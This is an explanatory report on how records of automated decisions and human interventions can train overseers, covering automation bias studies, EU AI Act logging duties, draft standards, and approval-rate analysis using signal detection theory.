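# Using records of automated decisions and human interventions to train human overseers

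## What do overseers have to learn, and what can records teach them?

Many organisations let software make decisions that their staff used to make, such as whether a claimant gets a benefit, which scan needs a second look, or whether a payment is probably fraud. Usually a person, the overseer, still watches the outputs and steps in when one is wrong or dangerous. The software commonly keeps a log as well. A full entry, called a decision record, contains what went into the system, what came out, what the overseer saw and did, and how the matter ended, if anyone found out. After a year an organisation may have many thousands of these entries. They are an obvious source of training material for new overseers, but how much overseers can learn from them depends on what overseers need to know.

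### The overseer's job

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is deliberate in that someone has to assign the role, as the EU's AI Act prescribes for high-risk systems, and train the person who fills it. It is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a high number of interventions does not by itself show that oversight works. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives a shorter definition, in which at least one person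 monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. This definition covers simple rule-based software as well as AI.

Gaube and colleagues describe the overseer's work as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In their example, a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist notices a false alarm or a missed finding, judges that the mistake endangers the patient, decides to override the tool and changes the report. An override replaces the system's output with the overseer's own decision. An overseer can also intervene by stopping a process, delaying it or passing the case to someone else. The overseer must first notice a problem, which Gaube and colleagues treat as a matter of signal detection. The overseer picks up cues, such as a broken rule or a low confidence score, until the evidence is strong enough to act on.

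All of this is real-time oversight, which deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight examines many outputs together, often over days or weeks. In the same hospital, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns in the tool's mistakes, a committee may restrict the tool to certain patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it and report to the vendor. There is also a compliance layer for enforcing regulations and contracts. One person can work in more than one layer. For example, the radiologist who corrects a report may also flag a pattern of similar mistakes. Records connect the layers because the people who watch single outputs produce them, and those who review many outputs together decide what to do with them, including whether anybody should learn from them.

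### An invented benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits office uses software that makes 10,000 decisions a month on claims, and 100 of them are wrong. Ninety-nine of these are everyday errors, such as a slight underpayment that someone can correct later. The other is a serious failure, meaning a wrong output whose harm is grave or hard to reverse, such as stopping a family's income so that they lose their home. Twenty overseers review 500 decisions each, so each decision is reviewed by one person.

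On average, then, an overseer sees five wrong outputs and 495 right ones a month. She sees a serious failure about once every twenty months, which limits what she can learn about such failures from her own work.

### The task, the system's faults and the price of acting

An overseer of benefit decisions has to know benefit law and how to read a claim, and automation may erode that knowledge. The EDPS quotes Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that a person cannot check in real time whether a computer follows its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions are acceptable. To do that, the overseer needs an idea of the right answer that is independent of the machine. But people who rely on AI get less practice and feedback, and Gaube and colleagues warn that they may lose the expertise that oversight needs. There is limited evidence of this from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*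 (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports a colonoscopy study in which the detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancer) was 28.4% before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards, when the doctors worked without it. Other causes could explain the drop, so the study is a reason for concern but not a reliable measure of lost skill.

An overseer can know benefit law without knowing where this particular software goes wrong. It might, for example, mistake some four-weekly payslips for weekly ones and so overstate the claimant's income fourfold. An experienced caseworker might never think to check for that mistake, because her human colleagues don't make it. Developers can list the faults they know of in a manual, but an overseer who has read that the software sometimes confuses pay periods may still miss the error in a file where every figure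 looks plausible. The EDPS therefore wants training to explain the system's capabilities and limits, include a sample of cases in which it failed, and teach overseers how to respond to at least the most common failures. Cases are also the only place to find faults that nobody has discovered yet, since a manual can't list them.

General instruction about AI seems to be a poor substitute. Sánchez reports a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. The trial does not show whether the training helped somewhat, since that would take a comparison with untrained physicians. The effect might be small because knowing that AI makes mistakes does not tell a doctor which particular outputs are wrong.

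Then the overseer has to know when acting is worth it. Interventions cost effort, money and time, and they can themselves be mistaken. Suppose a closer look at a claim costs the office €20 and always settles the matter, while catching an everyday error averts €400 of harm. If *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, the look pays for itself when

*p* × 400 > 20,

that is, when *p* is above 5%. The average output in the office has a 1% chance of being wrong. So the overseer should let most outputs pass, and look closer where something in the file makes an error at least five times likelier than usual. For a serious failure that would do €40,000 of harm the threshold falls to 0.05%, or one in 2,000. An overseer who acts at that threshold will find nothing 1,999 times out of 2,000 and will still be right to look.

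Managers can and should explain in a manual how serious each kind of mistake is. As the EDPS points out, wrongly flagging a legitimate payment annoys a bank customer, while missing a breast cancer can be fatal, and overseers need to know which mistake to watch for. But no manual can supply *p*, the probability of an error given what a particular file looks like. Overseers learn to estimate it by seeing many files and finding out afterwards which ones were wrong. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes among the things that help overseers interpret cues, along with clear standards, training, and records that let people trace what happened.

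Written instructions can teach overseers the rules of the task, the controls, the known faults and the prices, but overseers need cases to learn how to recognise a fault in a live file and judge how likely it is.

But training cannot fix some failures of oversight, such as a payslip missing from the screen or an overseer who has no authority to reopen a claim. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support, and advisers could formally override it. According to the EDPS, the advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Better case studies would have addressed at most one of these problems.

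### How people go wrong beside a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. The EDPS illustrates it with a 2023 experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

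| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half right when the system's suggestion was wrong. The size of the drop needs careful interpretation, because the percentages compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not assisted reading with unassisted reading, and because an error rate of 30% in the main set is high. Sánchez classes simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, which seems fair. The researchers used the first ten mammograms as a training set, and the system was right on all ten. The experiment does not show how much that contributed to the drop. But people learn from cases even when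 nobody means to teach them, and an overseer in the benefits office learns in the same way from the 495 right outputs they see each month.

The bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. One is an omission error, which is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a pilot study led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted mammograms on their own and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For cancers the tool failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader catches) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking also showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on those images, so the readers seem to have searched them a little less.

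An overseer makes a commission error by following the system's output when it is wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false markings, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. The Nottingham readers did not follow their tool's false alarms either, and on those cases they correctly cleared more mammograms with the AI than without it. Both studies are small, but they suggest that the mistake an overseer needs to guard against depends on the tool and on the overseer, and that a general warning about automation bias will not cover this.

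Complacency means checking an automated system less than its known reliability justifies. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. In the benefits office, an overseer who also answers the phone might stop opening payslips because the last 300 outputs were fine. Her approvals would look the same as a careful colleague's until a wrong output arrived, which could take a long time.

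### From a decision to a lesson

For example, the software reads a cleaner's four-weekly payslip as a weekly one and refuses her benefit. The refusal is the decision, and the overseer's choice to let it stand is the response. The log stores the payslip, the refusal, what was on the overseer's screen and the overseer's approval, which together make up the record. Two months later the cleaner appeals, and a senior caseworker finds that she was entitled to the benefit. This later verdict on the right decision is the reference judgement, which can come from an outcome or from expert reviewers. A trainer then selects the case from the log for other overseers to work through, because they are likely to meet the same fault. When the next four-weekly payslip comes in, one of them checks it more carefully, and her response to that decision becomes part of a new record.

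Each step depends on the one before. If the log omits what was on the screen, nobody can tell whether the overseer overlooked the payslip or was never shown it. Without a reference judgement, the trainer knows what overseers did but not whether they were right, so the course could present an override that replaced a correct output with a wrong one as good practice.

The EDPS asks for feedback loops that link audit findings both to updates of the system and to the training of its operators. These two uses of the same record are easy to confuse because both are called training. Developers retrain a model on new examples to change its future outputs. Gaube and colleagues count this as systemic oversight, alongside changes to the task, the staff or the organisation. Training overseers changes how people respond to the outputs but leaves the outputs themselves as they were.

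For the payslip fault, a repair is clearly better, since otherwise twenty people have to watch indefinitely for an error that a developer could remove. Training the overseers makes sense while they wait for the repair, and for faults that nobody has traced or knows how to fix. Repairs can also make training out of date. Once the developers have repaired the payslip reader, overseers who have learnt to distrust four-weekly payslips will go on stopping correct outputs, and the trainer's collection of cases will describe software the office no longer runs. Somebody therefore has to review the collection after each update. If a verdict in the record is wrong, developers who treat it as correct will build the error into the model, and trainers who do so will teach it to all twenty overseers.

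## What do organisations record about machine outputs and human responses?

Most computer system logs are kept so that engineers can find out why something crashed or auditors can find out who approved what. A trainer needs a record with enough information to put a second overseer in the first one's position, let them decide, and then tell them whether they were right. For the cleaner whose four-weekly payslip the software mistook for a weekly one, such a record could look like this.

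| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Input | Claim form, declaring about €1,000 a month; payslip for 2 February to 1 March 2026, gross pay €920 |
| Model version | Eligibility software 4.2 |
| Output and confidence | Refuse; confidence 96%. Pay period: weekly. Monthly income: €3,987. Limit: €1,500 |
| Overseer's judgement before seeing the output | Grant |
| What the screen showed | Refusal, monthly income and limit; link to the payslip, not opened |
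| Time spent | 41 seconds between output and reply, 10 March 2026 |
| Action | Approved the refusal |
| Stated reason | "Income above limit", chosen from a list |
| Later outcome | Appeal on 11 May. On 20 May a senior caseworker finds that the claimant was entitled and that the software misread the pay period |

The software treated the cleaner's four-weekly pay of €920 as weekly pay and calculated a monthly income of €3,987 (920 × 52 ÷ 12). The cleaner's real monthly income was about €997 (920 × 13 ÷ 12), well under the limit. The overseer had read the claim form and expected the claim to be granted, but when she saw the refusal, she approved it without opening the payslip.

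### What each field makes possible

A trainer can describe a case without the input, but learners need it to work through the case themselves. The office has to keep the claim as it stood on 10 March, because the cleaner may have sent in more payslips by May, and a learner who sees those has an easier task than the overseer had.

The trainer needs the model version to check whether the office still runs the software that made the mistake, so that she can remove cases that a repair has made obsolete.

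The output field should hold more than the final answer. The EDPS points out that what a system presents to its user often rests on a series of intermediate steps and decisions. Here the decisive step is the software's reading of the pay period as "weekly". A trainer who has only the refusal and the income figure can see that the income is wrong but has to guess why, and so can't teach overseers what to look for. The EDPS also wants systems to give operators a confidence score, a number for how reliable the output is. If the office stores these scores alongside the outcomes, it can work out how often outputs scored above 95% were right, and whether that holds for four-weekly payslips. Without those records, overseers can't learn how far to trust a score of 96%.

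Organisations can easily leave out what the overseer's screen showed, because engineers can usually reconstruct the data without it. In this case, the log contained the word "weekly" but the overseer's screen did not. If a trainer prints the whole log entry as an exercise, learners get a clue the overseer never had, and most will find the error and wonder how anybody missed it. To make the exercise fair, the trainer needs to know which figures were visible, which were behind a link, and whether the overseer clicked it.

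The overseer's judgement before seeing the output is probably the rarest field and the one that changes the diagnosis most. In this record it is "grant", so she had the right answer and dropped it when the machine's output differed. She needs practice in following up such differences. If it had been "refuse", she may have misjudged the claim by herself, and a refresher on benefit law might help. Without this field, the record would look the same in both cases.

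In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor they frequently followed the tool. A file with a "high" score and a matching decision doesn't show whether the officer agreed with the tool or deferred to it.

If each judgement in advance takes two minutes, though, an overseer with 500 decisions a month would spend almost 17 hours on them. The office could ask for one in only one decision out of twenty, chosen at random. Each overseer would then spend 50 minutes a month, and the twenty overseers would still record 500 judgements between them.

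Time spent on a file is easy to record but hard to interpret. Forty-one seconds is too short to open and read a payslip, so a trainer can use the figure to show that no real check took place. Nine minutes could mean a careful check or a phone call. Trainers need these times to teach which files deserve a minute and which deserve ten, though even with them they can teach this only roughly.

Logs need to record more about an overseer's response than whether they approved or overrode the output. An overseer might ask an applicant for another payslip, hold the case for a day or pass it to a colleague who then approves it. If the log keeps only the final decision, the case passed to a colleague looks like an ordinary approval, and trainers can't use it to teach overseers when to ask for help.

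The record of an action also needs the reason for it, since people can be right by accident. A colleague might have overridden the same refusal because the cleaner's address was out of date. Granting the benefit would still have been correct, but a trainer who didn't know the reason might present the case to learners as skilled detection of a payslip fault that nobody had noticed.

The later outcome is usually added last and comes from another source, in this case the appeals team. It must have the same case number as the original decision, or nobody will connect the two. Most decisions will have no later outcome, because most claimants don't appeal. Overseers can practise on these cases but can't get feedback.

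### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. The benefits office is a deployer. Three articles matter most for decision records, and the wording below comes from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

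Article 12 is about logs. As reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, it obliges high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logging must capture events relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have undergone a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market;
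- helping the deployer monitor its operation.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to decide against using the system, disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

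Article 26, as given in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. They must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it may present a risk, inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

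None of these duties applies yet. *Article 12* on the EU AI Act website gives the article's starting date as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Articles 14 and 26 start on the same dates, because the provision on dates, printed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, groups together the three sections of the Act that contain these articles. The 2027 date applies to the benefits office.

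The Act does not expressly require a log of what the overseer did, with one partial exception. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, the log must identify the people who verified a match. Normally at least two competent people must confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. Article 12 doesn't mention the verifiers' verdict, their reasons or how long they looked, so a log could meet its requirements without showing that they rejected a match.

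The narrower reading fits the words of the law better. Article 12 refers to tracing "the functioning of the system", and the duty to keep logs covers only what the system itself generates, which excludes a reason that the overseer types into a separate case file. One can argue for a broader reading, because an override is plausibly an event that helps a deployer monitor how the system operates, and the system can automatically log an override if the overseer makes it by clicking a button inside the system. Still, an organisation that wants records for training shouldn't count on the law to require them.

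Similarly, Article 26 requires overseers to be trained but does not mention using logs to train them. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, weakened the Act's more general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. Article 26 still requires trained overseers for high-risk systems.

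The six-month minimum may also be too short. The cleaner appealed after two months, but suppose another family loses its home after eight, and a court examines the refusal a year later. An office that deletes its logs at six months would then have a reference judgement but no log of the decision to pair it with. The most serious cases are often slow, so a short retention period can delete the records that trainers have the fewest of.

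### The draft standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into specifications. If the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The standards are late, and the EU gives the delay as one reason compliance has been more burdensome than expected.

Two draft standards concern logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European EN 18229-1. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that EN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. On its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute DIN also lists the European adoption of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. The published schedules point to May and June 2027 for the European versions, which would leave providers about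 six months before the first duties apply.

The draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), goes further than the Act on human responses. It gives a "user override event" as an example of what a log entry can record, and allows for manual notes and screenshots. It also has a clause on logging triggered by human oversight, which VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineers' association, describes as covering interventions by users or operators. If this stays in the final text, a system built to the standard will probably log overrides. It may not log when an overseer reviews an output and accepts it, since that isn't an intervention.

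In VDE's summary, the information to log is mainly error codes, severity levels, retries, fallbacks and escalation steps, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These fields are useful when a program crashes, but the payslip fault produces no error code, because the software reads the document, calculates an income and refuses the claim without any technical failure.

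The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), takes a narrower view of the purpose of logs. It defines traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that it operated as the approved version and within its intended purpose. They can verify this without knowing what the overseer thought. Two details of the draft are more helpful to a trainer. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that fails to happen, which might cover an overseer who doesn't respond to an alert. And where harm is irreversible, it would require providers to have logs kept until the harm can be identified and attributed, which would help in the case of the family who loses its home after eight months.

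A companion draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), deals with oversight itself. It is an edition of the European text and has clauses on retrospective review, override functions, training material for overseers and testing for automation bias. Public comment closes on 7 October 2026, according to its DIN page. Together, the two European drafts could eventually link the log to the training, but for now each organisation has to make that link itself.

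### Three existing designs

Records of human intervention already exist in many places, and their designs differ most in what starts an entry.

A coding agent is an AI program that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Such agents typically ask for permission before certain actions, and the log then holds the command, the time and the reply. The programmer can usually allow the action once, refuse it, or allow all actions of the same kind from then on. A programmer who chooses the last option for one harmless deletion may also be permitting the next forty. Unless the log marks which permissions came from a person and which from a standing rule, all forty-one look like human approvals, so a high approval figure may reflect a few standing permissions.

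One advantage of this design is that a programmer who refuses a command often types what the agent should do instead, because the agent needs an instruction to continue. The programmer therefore has a motive to write down a reason that the trainer can use. Later changes to the code can serve as a rough measure of the outcome, for example if the programmer undoes the agent's edit the next day. The log generally doesn't show whether the programmer read the command before allowing it.

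In self-driving cars, the overseer may be a test driver behind the wheel or a remote assistant who helps when the car gets stuck. On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations that change what manufacturers must report about takeovers. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* lists them as in force. The old rules required manufacturers to report every disengagement (deactivation of the autonomous mode), including precautionary and routine ones. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, manufacturers must now report a test driver's takeover only if it responds to a system failure, which is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

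The California DMV had a good reason for this change. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department says that manufacturers were overreporting routine deactivations that had nothing to do with safety, and that it wants to capture the incidents that matter. But a trainer needs a wider range of cases than a regulator looking for dangerous faults. Suppose test drivers take over 1,000 times, and the system had failed in 50 of those cases. The old reports would contain all 1,000 cases and the new ones only the 50. A new driver could learn from the 50 what a failure looks like, but not when a takeover is unnecessary, because the unnecessary takeovers have been removed. The new reports would also leave out cases in which a driver braked early because a cyclist looked unsteady and nobody will ever know whether the car would have coped.

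These rules limit only what manufacturers report to the DMV. Manufacturers can keep records of every takeover, and those that train drivers should. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. It also announces new reporting on system failures, hard braking and immobilisations (when a vehicle gets stuck). Inside Global Tech notes that the reporting duties vary with the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver. Knowing only that a car got stuck is of limited use for training a remote assistant. A course would need the images the assistant saw, the question the car sent, the assistant's answer, the delay and what the car did next.

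In hospital prescribing, unlike in the benefits office, the doctor decides first and the software then raises an alert if it finds a problem, such as a drug interaction or an allergy on file. If the doctor overrides the alert and goes ahead, the software commonly prompts for a reason from a short list, such as "patient has tolerated this before", "will monitor" or "benefit outweighs risk", often with a box for free text. These reason codes are easy to count and sort, and some can be checked. For example, if a doctor chose "will monitor", a reviewer can look for the blood test that should have followed.

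However, the software prompts for a reason only when a doctor overrides an alert. A doctor who follows a mistaken alert and withholds a useful drug has made a commission error, but she isn't asked to explain it. Reason codes therefore give trainers plenty of material about doctors who trusted the software too little and hardly any about those who trusted it too much.

To learn when to intervene, overseers need to see both right and wrong outputs, with examples of people stopping each kind and letting it through. The coding agent's log can contain all four combinations, as long as the agent asked for permission. The old Californian reports contained both justified and needless takeovers, but not the drives in which a driver should have taken over and didn't. The new ones contain mostly justified takeovers. The hospital's log begins with an alert, so it has no entry when the software misses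 a dangerous combination of drugs. Examples of omission errors have to come from somewhere else, such as incident reports.

### What a fuller record costs

Storage is a minor problem for an office that handles documents. If each decision comes with a one-megabyte screenshot, 10,000 decisions a month add up to 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Video from a fleet of cars takes far more space, and the ISO/IEC draft says that logging adds complexity, costs money and can slow a system down. It adds that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running. The benefits office, for example, may well discover the payslip fault and only then notice that its log never stored the pay period. An office that reviews its log fields once or twice a year loses less information this way than one that settles them permanently at the start.

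Privacy is harder to handle, because the cleaner's record holds her income and her employer's payslip, as well as the overseer's speed and change of mind. Under the ISO/IEC draft, privacy can limit both what a log contains and how long an organisation keeps it. The draft also provides for de-identification, which removes the link between the data and the person. For training, the office can replace the cleaner's name and employer. But a careful clerk might also delete the exact dates on the payslip, which show that the pay covers four weeks, and trainees could not then solve the case. Whoever removes personal details has to know what the case is meant to teach. Here, they can shift both dates by the same number of days instead of deleting them.

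A log of an overseer's response times and reversals can also be used to monitor her as an employee, which may change how she works. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before the workers become subject to a high-risk AI system at work, but Eduverse's copy of the article doesn't mention recording overseers' own responses.

The main burden of keeping these records is probably the overseers' time, most of which goes into filling in the field for reasons. Thirty seconds of typing per decision comes to 83 hours a month across the office. An overseer with a full queue gains nothing from typing a reason, so she probably won't always do it carefully. If the box is optional, she can leave it blank. If the software requires an entry, she can type "ok" or pick the first item on the list. That may be worse than a blank, because a reader can see that a blank is missing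 information but could mistake a habitual "income above limit" for a real reason. In the cleaner's record, the stated reason only repeats the software's output.

Missing reasons also skew the collection. Overseers skip the reason most often when they are in a hurry, so cases with a good explanation will tend to come from quiet days. A course built from them would include few decisions made under pressure, when people are most likely to miss something.

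The office could ask for reasons only for overrides and a random sample of approvals. With 300 overrides and 500 sampled approvals, the time spent giving reasons would fall from 83 hours to under seven. The office could also replace "Why?" with a question that has a checkable answer, such as "Which document did you compare with the income figure?" An overseer who hasn't opened the payslip can still give a false answer, but the click log will show that she didn't open it. To find out how many reasons are chosen out of habit, the office can shuffle the list for a few weeks. If overseers choose "income above limit" much less often when it moves from first place to fifth, a good share of the earlier entries came from its position on the screen.

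## What do approval and override rates say about the quality of oversight?

The approval rate, the share of reviewed outputs that overseers let stand, is the easiest figure to calculate from such a log because it requires only a count of their decisions, not reasons, screenshots or later outcomes. A very high rate could mean that nobody is checking or that the software rarely makes mistakes. If one output in a hundred is wrong, an overseer who never errs approves 99%.

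### Two teams that approve 97%

In another invented example, two teams each review 10,000 benefit decisions, of which 100 are wrong. Each team overrides 300 decisions. Team A's overrides include 60 of the wrong decisions, while Team B's include only 10.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Overrides of wrong decisions | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Overrides of correct decisions | 240 of 9,900 | 290 of 9,900 |
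| Hit rate | 60% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.4% | 2.9% |

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs on which the overseer intervened, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs on which she intervened. Team A catches six times as many errors as Team B, but the approval rate doesn't show this difference.

If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

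override rate = *p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Here *p* is 1%, so the hit rate adds little to the sum. A team with 300 overrides could have caught none of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%, or all of them, with a false-alarm rate of 2.0%. When errors are rare, the approval rate mostly measures how often overseers leave correct outputs alone.

Suppose each override is a closer look that, as before, costs €20 and saves €400 if it catches an error. Each team then spends €6,000 on its 300 looks. Team A averts €24,000 of harm and Team B only €4,000, so the office would be better off without Team B.

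The results are worse if nobody takes a closer look at overridden cases and an override simply turns a refusal into a grant, or the reverse. Every override of a correct decision then creates a new error. The software alone would have left 100 wrong decisions. Team A removes 60 of these errors but adds 240, which leaves 280, and Team B leaves 380. Even Team A's work is then worthwhile only if the errors it removes are on average more than four times as harmful as the ones it adds.

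To find the hit rate, the office needs reference judgements on approved decisions as well as overridden ones. If it checks only the overrides, it will learn that 60 of Team A's were justified but miss the 40 errors the team approved.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A manager who wants Team B to catch more errors might tell it to be more suspicious. The hit rate would go up, but so would the false-alarm rate, because the team would override more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones. Signal detection theory treats the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones and the readiness to override as separate.

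In this theory every output arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more of it on average than correct ones, but both vary, so the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The response criterion is the level of suspicion at which the overseer intervenes. If suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of output, then

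d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*),

where z turns a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For the two teams this gives

Team A: d′ = z(60%) − z(2.4%) ≈ 0.25 + 1.97 ≈ 2.2

Team B: d′ = z(10%) − z(2.9%) ≈ −1.28 + 1.89 ≈ 0.6.

A team that picked its overrides at random would have a d′ of zero, so Team B is a little better than a lottery.

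The usual measure of the criterion is

c = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)].

The value of c is zero when the share of wrong outputs an overseer misses equals the share of correct outputs she stops, and positive when she is more reluctant to act than that. Some reluctance is reasonable when 99 outputs in 100 are correct. Team A's c is about 0.9 and Team B's is about 1.6, although both teams override equally often. They differ because c is measured from the midpoint between the average correct output and the average wrong output, and these averages are closer together for Team B. Measured from the average correct output, the two teams' thresholds are almost the same, at 2.0 and 1.9 standard deviations.

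With its present d′, Team B could match Team A's hit rate only by overriding about 36% of the correct decisions, or some 3,600, so telling it to be more suspicious is bad advice. It needs to learn what a wrong decision looks like, or to see more of the file on its screen. Team A could raise its hit rate to 80%, but it would then make about 820 false alarms. Its approval rate would drop to 91%, though the team would be no better at telling wrong decisions from correct ones. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

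These measures are reliable only when there are many wrong outputs. One overseer in the benefits office sees about five a month, so a single lucky catch moves her monthly hit rate by 20 percentage points. The office should pool results from a whole team or a whole year before it decides who needs training. d′ also assumes a normal curve, and when false alarms are this rare, its value depends heavily on the shape of the curve's tail.

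### The 95% figure from Spain

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a form, and VioGén returns one of five risk levels, which determines how much police protection the woman gets. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed the recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether the officers judge independently.

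Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes the 95% figure from a 2014 doctoral thesis; the auditors did not measure it themselves. Catanzaro's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also traces it to a 2014 study. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), which carries reporting by The New York Times, reports that officials were still giving a figure of about 95% ten years later. The officials may have counted again or repeated the old number.

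Accepting a score also doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with it. Eticas explains that officers can raise a score but never lower it. If they raised the 5% of scores they thought were too low and thought another 20% were too high, the log would still show them accepting 95%.

Catanzaro reports a 2017 study by the psychologist in charge of VioGén and his team, which put the system's AUC between 0.658 and 0.8. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen woman who suffers another attack has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who doesn't. On the assumptions above, that range corresponds to a d′ between about 0.6 and 1.2. At that accuracy, officers who know something the form leaves out should find a fair number of scores to correct, but officers who know nothing more might only make the scores worse.

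Interior Ministry figures in The Star show that about 8% of the women with a negligible-risk score and 14% of those with a low-risk score reported further harm. Not all of these scores were mistakes, since some women at low risk will still be harmed. In a judicial review of 98 homicides, 55 of the victims (56%) had scores at one of these two levels, compared with about 87% of all active cases in Eticas's figures for 2021. Although the years don't match exactly, the comparison suggests that the score carried some information about who was in danger but failed to flag more than half of the women who died.

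None of this shows the officers' own hit rate. To measure it, the ministry would have to find out how often officers had raised the scores of women who were later attacked, and allow for the attacks that extra protection prevented.

The Eticas audit cites research suggesting that officers relied on the automatic score more when the pandemic added to their workload. This is more worrying than the 95% itself, because if agreement rises with workload while the cases stay much the same, officers are probably checking less.

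### Permission prompts in a coding agent

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The post describes an alternative to these prompts in which a separate AI classifier decides which actions may go ahead. The approval rate had risen to 97% by 7 August 2026, when Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

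Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. The rate alone is not enough to show this. Refusals fell from 7% to 3% between the two posts, but the agent may have improved, and the mix of users and prompts may have changed. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

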